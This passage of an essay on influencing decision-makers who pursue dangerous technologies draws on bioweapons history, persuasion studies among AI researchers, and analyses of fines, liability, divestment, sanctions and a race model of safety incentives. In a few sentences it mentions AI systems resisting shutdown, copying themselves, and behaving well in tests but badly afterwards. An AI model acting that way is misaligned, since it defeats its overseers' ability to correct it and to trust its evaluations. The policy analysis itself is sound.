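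Nixon could also easily give the critics what they asked for. Protests against the Vietnam War had drawn attention to the American use of tear gas and herbicides, and an accident with nerve gas near an Army testing ground in Utah had killed thousands of sheep the year before. Renouncing germ weapons let him answer some of this criticism without touching the nuclear arsenal or the war. The formal order, the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer to the two categories separately, which made it easier to give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones. The government added toxins to the ban in February 1970, destroyed the whole biological stockpile over the next three years, and continued research on defenses.

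So expert argument can end a weapons programme, though conditions in this case were unusually favorable. The programme's benefit was small, the president had a substitute he trusted more, and his own defense secretary agreed with the outsiders. Nobody can credibly tell the head of an AI company that the product is useless, but it might be possible to argue that a particular step, such as releasing it a few months earlier than planned, would be useless.

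### Why the Soviet programme grew anyway

Soviet leaders drew no such conclusion. Leitenberg recounts that the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The negotiators had removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the original British draft. The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight of these were standby factories, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

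One possible reason is that the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After November 1969, a double agent kept passing on messages claiming that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

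Historians can't be certain how much harm this did. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, their book calls the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that it may have led to the huge growth of the Soviet anthrax programme in particular. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former officials and senior weapons scientists, and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the expansion began, so they are weak evidence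 of what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, also helped persuade the Soviet leadership to expand its programme. According to one of the programme's scientists, it was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed to apply the new biotechnology to weapons, and he probably argued that the Pentagon would do the same. Several former weapons scientists later said that he had no personal interest in weapons research and saw it as a way to gain political power and direct money to scientists he favored. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but that one weapon would get full support.

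Like Meselson, Ovchinnikov had expertise and access to the people in charge, but he used them to promote the weapons. Soviet leaders also had no good way to check what the Americans were doing, because a factory for germs looks much like a factory for vaccines and the treaty provided no inspectors. Nixon had given up the weapons but could not assure Soviet leaders that he had.

### How far argument moves informed people

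Gates's interviews in February and March 2022 are the largest attempt to find out what effect a single conversation about AI risk can have. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes the interviews, which were with 97 AI researchers and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and the other five were recommended informally. In each interview, Gates presented arguments for concern and discussed what the researcher thought of them. These included the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

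Five or six months later, 51% of the participants said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work. Of the 58 who answered when asked whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, 24 (41%) said yes. But Shermohammed and Gates warn that the interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the others had, the figure would be about 25%. The study had no comparison group, and people may exaggerate the effect of a friendly conversation when the interviewer writes to ask about it. Even so, the gap between 51% and 15% suggests that beliefs changed much more often than conduct did. Many of the researchers interviewed thought that somebody else was already dealing with the problem.

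People who have already thought hard about the question change their beliefs less. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records of predicting events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that would change each other's minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant spent 31.

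The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several participants gave reasons unconnected with the debate. For instance, three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates credited the political and public attention that AI had begun to receive after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not to blame for the remaining disagreement. The experiment was small, and the organizers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results are better evidence about committed opponents than about an undecided board member.

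It also found that the sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The AI incidents of 2026 are relevant here. But the two groups expected even one of the best such tests to narrow the gap between them, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an informative result with a sceptic whose estimate starts at 1%. The worrying outcome, which he thinks has a 20% chance, would raise his estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. Whether their own peers changed their minds was also highly informative for each group, which is another reason to choose the messenger with care.

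Persuaders may not need to close the gap between risk estimates. One participant said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". A persuader who has failed to change someone's estimate can still ask what policies it would justify.

*Why They Disagree*, a more recent working paper from the business school INSEAD, looks for the premise that divides the two sides by sorting arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It finds that the dispute over extinction rests mainly on a causal question, whether people can design a complex system to behave as intended or whether its behavior emerges in ways they cannot control. The two sides differ much less about values. If this is right, sceptics need to see how control could fail, and telling them that extinction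 would be terrible will do little to persuade them. But podcast guests are confident public speakers, and people inside a company may disagree for other reasons.

Ignorance partly explains why some experts are unconcerned. In a 2025 survey of 111 experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew more, or perhaps they had never read about the danger because they did not take it seriously. Gates's results give some support to the first explanation, since only 41% of the researchers interviewed had heard of AI alignment beforehand, and many said that the conversation had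 affected them.

None of these studies tracked what the leaders of an AI company did after hearing the arguments. Those leaders have already heard them and have far more at stake than a forecaster, so the Forecasting Research Institute's results are probably the better guide to how they would respond.

### Why people reject sound warnings

People judge evidence differently when they have a stake in the answer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda demonstrated this in 1987 by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, since the claimed danger did not apply to them, and women showed it only when the article described the health risk as serious.

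Kunda's result complicates the appeal to self-interest. A warning that a project could kill the person running it gives that person a reason to stop, but also a reason to find fault with the warning. Accepting the warning would require the founder of an AI company to give up a fortune and admit that years of work had been a mistake, while the women in the experiment only had to drink less coffee. It may therefore help to ask for a judgement before the listener's interests are involved. For instance, before seeing any test results, a board could agree on which ones would stop a release.

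People also deny a problem when they dislike the remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in 2014. In one of their experiments, Americans read a statement that the world would warm by 3.2 degrees over the century, together with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise that much. When it relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief. Supporters of gun control likewise played down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

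The Republicans had read the same scientific statement in both cases, so more climate science would not have helped the doubters. A persuader who opens by demanding a permanent ban on a company's main product can expect its managers to find fault with the evidence of danger. It might be better to offer a remedy they would accept, or to settle the facts before discussing remedies. However, the participants were members of the public answering questions about national policy, and Campbell and Kay did not show that those who accepted the warming then acted on it. An acceptable remedy can also be too weak for the danger, so a campaigner may win agreement about a problem without getting anything that would solve it.

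Participants at BGI24 also considered the hope that a small disaster would shock everyone into taking the risk of a large one seriously. Wood lists several objections. People may respond to a narrow escape by saying that humanity is lucky, they may demand hasty action that makes things worse, and the disaster may turn out to be larger than expected.

Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) support the first objection. Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story. Some participants read that the mission had succeeded. Others read that the flaw had caused a problem, but that the position of the sun happened to let the craft send its data home. The rest read that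 the flaw had destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and lower after the failure.

In a second experiment, people decided whether a Mars rover should drive on when a storm threatened. Those who knew that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

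Surviving once is some evidence of safety, but usually very little. Suppose an engineer thinks a procedure is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% failure rate. After one run without an accident, the chance that the rate is 10% falls only from 50% to about 48%, and after ten such runs it is still about 28%. If a run revealed a fault and only luck prevented an accident, the engineer should become more worried.

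How people describe a near miss can change its effect. In later experiments on hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after an event they saw as a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when they saw the same kind of event as a disaster that almost happened. Someone reporting a near miss should therefore explain what would have happened if one lucky detail had been different. Wood prefers fiction to any real disaster, and his example is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. President Reagan watched it before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", though it is hard to separate the film's effect on his policy from that of other events that autumn.

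### When a warning starts a race

Persuasion can also backfire when the listener accepts only part of the message. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes someone who wants to convince a friend that AI will soon be very powerful and that building it hastily would be dangerous. The second claim makes little sense without the first, so they start with the first. The friend accepts that part, which is easier to understand, and rushes to help people or countries they like build AI before anyone else does.

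Karnofsky distinguishes a "competition" frame from a "caution" frame. The competition frame focuses on who builds powerful AI first, because that country or company may make the decisions that shape the future. The caution frame focuses on the danger that a furious race leaves everyone worse off, including the winner. People who favor the competition frame tend to want faster development at home and a harder line abroad, while people who favor the caution frame want more trust between governments, less investment in AI research and time to make the systems safe. Karnofsky sees merit in both, but he expects people to overrate competition by default. He worries most about national security officials, who are more used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries than about dangers that threaten every country at once.

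He reports having seen this happen several times but gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check how common it is. They can check two cases involving biological weapons. Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the wartime American programme, published an article and a book about such weapons shortly after the war. He meant them as a warning, but some Soviet weapons scientists later said they were the main reason their government decided to strengthen its own programme in the 1950s. In a 1999 memo, which a reporter later recovered from a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

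Solution aversion makes the problem worse. A company that wants to build AI, or a government that wants to lead in it, would most like to address the danger by building AI carefully before anyone else does. It can therefore accept everything a campaigner says about the danger and respond by speeding up development.

Karnofsky favors explaining the danger more, and he disagrees that attempts to raise awareness have so far done more harm than good. He wants people to understand how an AI system could develop dangerous aims of its own and harm the people who built it, because such a system is not worth racing to build. Calling AI "dangerous" does not convey this, because to many people the word suggests something powerful that they ought to have. He also wants them to know that a system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Otherwise, a few reassuring results might persuade them that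 the problem was solved.

Another reply is that the leading companies and governments already know that AI is powerful, so a campaigner who talks to them about its dangers is unlikely to start a race that has not started already. This reply is good for those audiences, but weaker for a country that has no large AI programme yet, or for an army that has not thought about what the newest systems could do for it.

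Advocates of blunter warnings could add that people who have heard nothing about the danger will not support restraint either. But even a minister who fully accepts that the race is dangerous to everyone may stay in it, because nobody has shown her that the other side would stop. A campaigner can at least ask her what she now thinks the government should do. If she answers that it should spend more on the country's own laboratories, she has taken in only the message that the technology is powerful.

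## Changing what the risky course pays

A decision-maker can fully understand the danger and still find the project worthwhile. In the earlier example, the actor gained 10 by proceeding and counted the added harm as 2, so it was 8 better off proceeding than abstaining. A certain penalty would have to exceed 8 to change that. If the actor sees only a one in ten chance of being penalized, the penalty has to exceed 80. A reward of more than 8 for abstaining would also work, as long as the actor loses it by proceeding, and so would anything that cut the benefit of proceeding to less than 2. This calculation leaves out motive, and payments sometimes weaken a moral motive that was already holding the actor back.

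### The instruments and how actors escape them

| Instrument | Who can apply it | How fast | How the target escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Regulators and courts | Years, with appeals | Hides the breach, or treats the fine as a business cost |
| Liability | People who suffer harm | Years after the harm | Disputes the cause, or goes bankrupt |
| Insurance | Insurers, if a law or a customer demands cover | At each renewal, usually yearly | Goes without, or insures itself |
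| Procurement rules | Governments and other large customers | Months, at the next contract | Sells to somebody else |
| Denial of inputs | Suppliers, and governments that control exports | Weeks or months | Stockpiles, smuggles, rents or finds substitutes |
| Divestment | Shareholders and lenders | Days to sell, years to have any effect | Finds other investors |
| Sanctions | Governments | Days to impose, often years to work | Trades with others, or makes powerless people bear the cost |
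| Rewards and paid alternatives | Governments, foundations and competitors | As soon as somebody pays | Takes the money and carries on in secret |

Customers, courts and regulators already give most companies some reason to make safe products. Askell and colleagues argue that these incentives may be too weak for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex system is, so they can't avoid dangerous ones or insist on paying less for them. They also have no reason to pay for the safety of strangers. For example, in 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which could have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

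Liability gives those bystanders a claim, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $500 billion caused $10 trillion of damage and a court held it responsible for everything, it could pay for only 5% of the damage, and its shareholders would lose no more than if the damage had been $1 trillion. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no court to sue in. Liability works best when the harm is big enough to be worth a lawsuit, small enough for the company to pay for, and easy to trace. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose work it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could prove which books were theirs, and copyright law set damages for each one. Someone whom a laboratory has exposed to a small risk of death has no comparable proof of harm and no damages set by law.

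Insurance makes a company pay before anything goes wrong, and an insurer can offer a lower premium in return for precautions. American nuclear operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund if any operator has a serious accident, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But the law that requires this, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, also caps the industry's liability, currently at about $16 billion, which makes it partly a subsidy. Insurers may also refuse risks they cannot estimate. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A refusal amounts to a ban where the law requires cover, but elsewhere the company operates without insurance.

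A large customer can refuse to buy from careless suppliers, which can change their incentives faster than a court case, but the customer may want something other than caution. For example, in early 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

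Unlike a fine, denying an actor its inputs slows the project before any harm occurs. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have responded by stockpiling and smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and buying from domestic manufacturers. The supplier also loses sales, which makes a ban hard to sustain. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell one of its more powerful chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Private suppliers have even less reason than governments to block sales. Google and Amazon could slow Anthropic by withholding computing power, but they own shares in it and would lose a major customer.

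### What AI laws can cost a developer

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the Commission will discover a breach and impose the maximum, the expected fine is €60 million, which is 0.3% of turnover, or about one day's revenue. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the expected fine is €300 million, or about five and a half days' revenue.

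The breach might be worth more than that. Suppose the developer can release a model a month earlier by skipping some required tests, and the model brings in half of the developer's revenue. The extra month adds about €830 million in sales, or €330 million in profit at a 40% margin. The breach would be unprofitable only if the chance of the maximum fine were above 55%. The fine is an even weaker deterrent for a fast-growing company, because if turnover has tripled since the previous year, the maximum fine is only 1% of current turnover.

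These figures are invented, and they leave out legal costs, damage to the company's reputation, and the Commission's power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. If a quarter of this developer's sales were in Europe, withdrawal would put €5 billion a year at risk, more than eight times the maximum fine. An order to withdraw is therefore the more serious threat, though European customers who depended on the model would oppose it too.

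The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, and it has been slow to use similar powers. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that speed, a developer that broke the AI Act in autumn 2026 would not be fined until late 2028, when the model would probably be obsolete.

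European regulators have used privacy law against one AI company, with limited success. The authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview AI €20 million for collecting photographs of people's faces without permission. The French regulator fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the original order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview, an American company with no office in the EU, has argued that European privacy law does not apply to it. A regulator has little power over a company with no assets or customers in its jurisdiction.

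American states impose much smaller penalties. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law of August 2025 lets the state fine a company up to $10,000 for offering therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional.

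A $1 million fine is almost no deterrent to taking dangerous risks. California's law punishes a developer for concealing or breaking its safety plan, but doesn't limit how much risk the developer may take. The law could still matter by producing information for investors, insurers and courts, whose decisions can involve more money than the state's fines.

### Why selling the shares does little

Selling a company's shares takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. Divestment can hurt the company only if so many investors avoid the shares that the price falls, which raises the company's cost of capital (the return it must offer those who finance it). Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) and concluded that it was too small to change what companies invest in. They also could not detect any effect on the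 cost of capital when a company's rating as socially responsible changed.

A standard model of share prices shows why. If the boycotted shares are about as volatile as the market as a whole, the additional return that the remaining investors demand is roughly

g / (1 − g) × d × m × (1 − ρ²)

where g is the share of all investors' wealth that joins the boycott, d is the boycotted companies' share of the market, m is the extra return that investors normally want for holding shares, and ρ is the correlation between the boycotted shares and the rest.

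Suppose m is 6%, ρ is 0.9, and investors with 20% of all wealth boycott an industry that makes up 5% of the market. The industry's cost of capital rises by about 0.014 percentage points, or $1.4 million a year for a company raising $10 billion. The effect is small mainly because share prices tend to rise and fall together, so the remaining investors can hold more of the boycotted shares and less of the others without taking much more risk. To raise the cost of capital by a full percentage point, the boycotters would have to own about 95% of all wealth.

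Critics answer that real investors are less flexible than this. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that shares in tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, which many institutions avoid, had earned about 3% a year more than comparable shares. This suggests that the companies paid more for capital, although investors may also have wanted compensation for the risk of lawsuits. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen point out that many funds must follow fixed rules about what they hold, and estimate that each dollar withdrawn from the stock market lowers its total value by about five dollars. But this estimate is for the whole market, and investors can replace one company's shares more easily than they can replace shares in general.

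A second objection is that successful divestment can backfire. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing became more expensive, while already clean companies hardly changed when theirs became cheaper. A company short of money may put off buying cleaner equipment, and a laboratory in the same position may cut its safety staff before cutting work on its main product.

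Berk and van Binsbergen advise investors to keep their shares and vote for better policies. This advice is sound for an ordinary public company, but not for one like Anthropic, whose founders control most shareholder votes. Refusing to provide new money is more promising. A developer that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars has only a few possible lenders and investors, and if one withdraws, the developer may not find a replacement in time. Some campaigners also value divestment because it damages a company's public standing, regardless of its effect on the share price.

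### How often sanctions work

Governments can't usually sue or fine one another, so they restrict trade, aid and finance. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) provides the most widely used count of the results, covering 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Its account of how sanctions work resembles the decision rule, in that the target gives way when it expects defiance to leave it worse off than compliance.

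*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the government imposing the sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. A success therefore needs at least a 3 on both scales, meaning that the government achieved at least part of its goal and the sanctions helped. Some cases count more than once because the goals were mixed or changed over time, which brings the total to 204 results.

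| Goal | Successes | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democracy | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

The political scientist Robert Pape had already rejected the method in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), where he reviewed the 40 successes that the study's previous edition claimed among 115 cases up to 1990. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the other side demanded, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and had no more credible reason for conceding. Only five cases met these criteria, about 4% of the 115. In 18 others, he concluded that force had decided the outcome, through military defeat or the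 threat of it, or through a foreign-backed coup or assassination. In eight, the target made no meaningful concession. Six were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for property that a government had seized, and three were impossible to judge. When he also removed failed cases that he thought did not belong in the data, the success rate was 5 out of 85, or 6%.

Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The study had credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, but the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and chosen a show of naval force. Other corrections depend on judgement. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France withdrew from Egypt under pressure from both superpowers. Pape attributes the withdrawal to a Soviet threat of nuclear attack, but many historians give more weight to the American refusal to support the pound until Britain agreed to leave.

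Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, defended it in an exchange that ended with Pape's reply, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. She said the study examined whether sanctions contributed to an outcome and never claimed that they caused it alone. Hufbauer later defended the count in Cato Unbound's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, but conceded that finding success in a third of the cases, which by then numbered 224, relied on "tolerant standards". David Baldwin, another political scientist, suggests that the two sides may be talking about different things.

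Pape set out to measure what sanctions achieve on their own, so he gave them no credit for making force more effective. His figure is the better guide for a government that has ruled out fighting, while Hufbauer and colleagues' is better for one that plans to combine several kinds of pressure. Neither figure supports relying on sanctions alone to stop a weapons programme that the target considers vital. Broad restrictions also seem to work better than narrow ones. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) gives the usual scholarly estimates of success rates as about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions, but about 20% for most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods.

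Whether sanctions succeed depends as much on the target as on the goal. Hufbauer and colleagues found that they succeeded 46% of the time when the two countries had been friendly and 19% when they had been antagonists. A friendly country usually has more trade to lose and worries less that giving way once will invite further demands. The success rate was 47% against democracies and 28% against autocracies. Sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national income when they succeeded and 1.6% when they failed, excluding those on Iraq, which were far more severe than any others. Not all of these differences held up when the study controlled for several factors at once, but the difference in cost was among the more reliable.

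Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.4. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that governments should impose the full penalty at once, before the target can find other suppliers and rally its public. The figures are weak support for this advice, because successful sanctions end when the target gives in, while governments often leave failed ones in place for years to avoid admitting defeat. Acting quickly also leaves less time to persuade other countries to join, and they found that among sanctions with the most ambitious goals, successes involved markedly more international cooperation than failures.

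Pape explains how countries hold out against sanctions. Citizens often rally to a government under foreign pressure, and officials find substitutes for goods the country can no longer buy. Rulers can also shift the burden onto people with no power. Under sanctions, black incomes in Rhodesia fell while the living standards of the governing white minority rose. Iraq lost 48% of its national income for more than five years without giving in. A measure can therefore do enormous damage to a country's economy while hardly affecting the person who makes the decision.

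### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed, so they may leave out many successes. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains the problem with a simple bargaining game. One government threatens sanctions, the target decides whether to concede, and if it refuses, the first government decides whether to carry out the threat. Sanctions hurt both sides. A target that would rather concede than suffer them should concede as soon as it believes the threat, and no sanctions follow. Governments therefore end up imposing sanctions mostly on targets that have already decided they can bear them or that doubted the threat.

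In a hypothetical set of 100 sanctions threats, 40 targets give in immediately. The other 60 refuse and face sanctions, and 12 of them eventually give in. A researcher who counts only the sanctions imposed will report a success rate of 20%, when the true rate is 52%.

Only five of the 116 cases in the older data ended with a threat, and Hufbauer and colleagues had coded four of those five as complete successes. Two of the four are also among the five successes that Pape accepted. In one, South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, and in the other, El Salvador kept three convicted murderers in prison. The remaining two are the League of Nations cases whose success Pape attributed to military threats.

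Governments have good reasons to keep such episodes secret, so Drezner studied disputes that leave more of a public record, in which the United States threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. Many of these disputes ended before sanctions were imposed, and in those the targets conceded significantly more than in the disputes where sanctions followed. Pape would exclude the trade disputes because, he argues, a state asked to give up territory or a weapon considers more than money. Drezner replies that telling a country to rewrite its laws is also a political demand, and that most of the older data consisted of requests for modest changes.

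Failed threats are also hard to see, because a government that makes a threat and then backs down has good reason to keep quiet about it. If another 40 governments in the imaginary example had refused, and the threatening side had quietly backed down each time, the true success rate would be 37%. So Drezner's argument shows the published rates are unreliable, and his evidence suggests they are too low, but nobody knows the correct figure.

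Nicholas Miller applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argues that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting them. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller also found that the more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to start a programme. Reviewers of his later book, in a roundtable published by the international security forum ISSF, generally thought it a strong contribution. They agreed that the effect of sanctions is very difficult to observe when leaders anticipate them in deciding whether to pursue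 a bomb.

Over the same period, most countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exporters tightened their controls on nuclear technology, and the Cold War ended. Countries that depend on the United States have more to lose by building a bomb, but they often also have its military protection and so have less need of one. The correlation with dependence fits both explanations. Still, Miller's result matches what the bargaining game predicts, and it implies that a penalty is most effective before an actor has invested much in the project. A company that has spent $100 billion on data centres has more reason to resist a new rule than it had before it built them.

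### Rewarding caution or punishing carelessness

Rewards can supplement penalties for defiance by making compliance more attractive. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend adding rewards when the demand is ambitious and no available sanction is severe enough. An offer to lift existing sanctions is also a reward, as it was with Libya, but the target has to believe that it will benefit. Companies may stay away from a country even after trade with it becomes legal, so Miller (2019) recommends making the relief prompt and meaningful, with government export credits and clear legal guidance if necessary.

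A paid alternative gives people another way to get what the dangerous work gave them, which for the Soviet biologists Ovchinnikov favored included research money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a center in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would not have to sell their skills to another weapons program. A scientist could take the grant and continue the old work, so such schemes need a way to check that the old work has stopped. Paying only dangerous people also gives others a reason to look dangerous.

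Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared rewards and punishments in a mathematical model of a technology race. The developers in the model compete in pairs over many rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs money and slows it down, or ignores them. The two share a small benefit in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize. If a careless developer wins, there is some chance of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning the most, and there are four to choose from:

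- always safe;
- always unsafe;
- always safe, and slow down a competitor that has just been unsafe, at some cost to one's own speed;
- always safe, and speed up a competitor that has just been safe, again at a cost to one's own speed.

Slowing a competitor down might mean reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, and speeding one up might mean sharing knowledge or staff.

If an unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one and the chance of disaster is p, two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones only if s × (1 − p) is more than 1. When s is 1.5, p has to be below 33%. But an unsafe developer also beats every safe one to the prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Incentives are needed only between 33% and 78%, where everyone would be better off if all developers were safe but unsafe behaviour still spreads.

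Within this range, punishment generally reduced carelessness at least as much as rewards did. It could help even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target, because slowing an unsafe developer takes away the reason for being unsafe. Rewards helped only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. If the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3, rewarding has the advantage over carelessness whenever p is above 44%, while being safe without giving rewards has it only when p is above 78%. Rewards did better than punishment only in cases like this, where the giver lost a lot of speed but the recipient gained far more. Few developers in the model gave rewards for long, since a safe developer can accept rewards without giving any, but those few made it easier for safe behaviour to spread.

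When p is below 33%, moving fast is better for everyone in the model, but strong punishment that does little harm to the punisher still suppresses it, along with useful innovation. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high from the start, as with new aircraft or medical products.

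The model uses no data from real companies, and it assumes that a disaster harms only the careless developer. That assumption matters a great deal for dangerous technologies. If a disaster also did outsiders as much harm as the prize is worth, speed would be better overall only when p was below about 17%. If the harm to outsiders were ten times as large, the limit would be 3%. For a technology that might kill millions of people, there would be almost no value of p at which punishment did harm by discouraging recklessness, so the case for starting with rewards would be much weaker.

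The punishments in the model also differ from those in current law because they slow the careless developer down, which a fine worth one day's revenue would not do. Cutting off its chips or withdrawing its product from sale comes closer. But Han and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might slow a competitor simply to get ahead, for instance through a cyberattack. A regulator with no stake in the race would be a more trustworthy judge of who deserves to be slowed down.

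## Using reputation with the audiences an actor cares about

A company that earns $1 million in 26 minutes can ignore a fine of that size, but it may not be able to ignore the publicity. Customers may leave, recruits may choose another employer, and a minister may stop taking the chief executive's calls. This expected loss is R in the decision rule, and critics can increase it without legal power.

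### How a bad name changes conduct

Criticism can change what an actor does only if the actor is expected to meet a standard and other people see the actor breach it. Those people must include somebody whose good opinion the actor needs, and the actor must be able to recover its reputation by stopping.

Unpaid taxes meet all four conditions. In an experiment published in 2018, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano wrote to more than 34,000 people in three American states whose names were already on public lists of tax debtors, and varied how visible the letters made the debt to the recipient's neighbours. Greater visibility made people who owed less than $2,500 more likely to pay, but had no clear effect on those who owed more. Shame may therefore have less effect on AI companies, because meeting the demands they face would cost them far more than a small tax bill.

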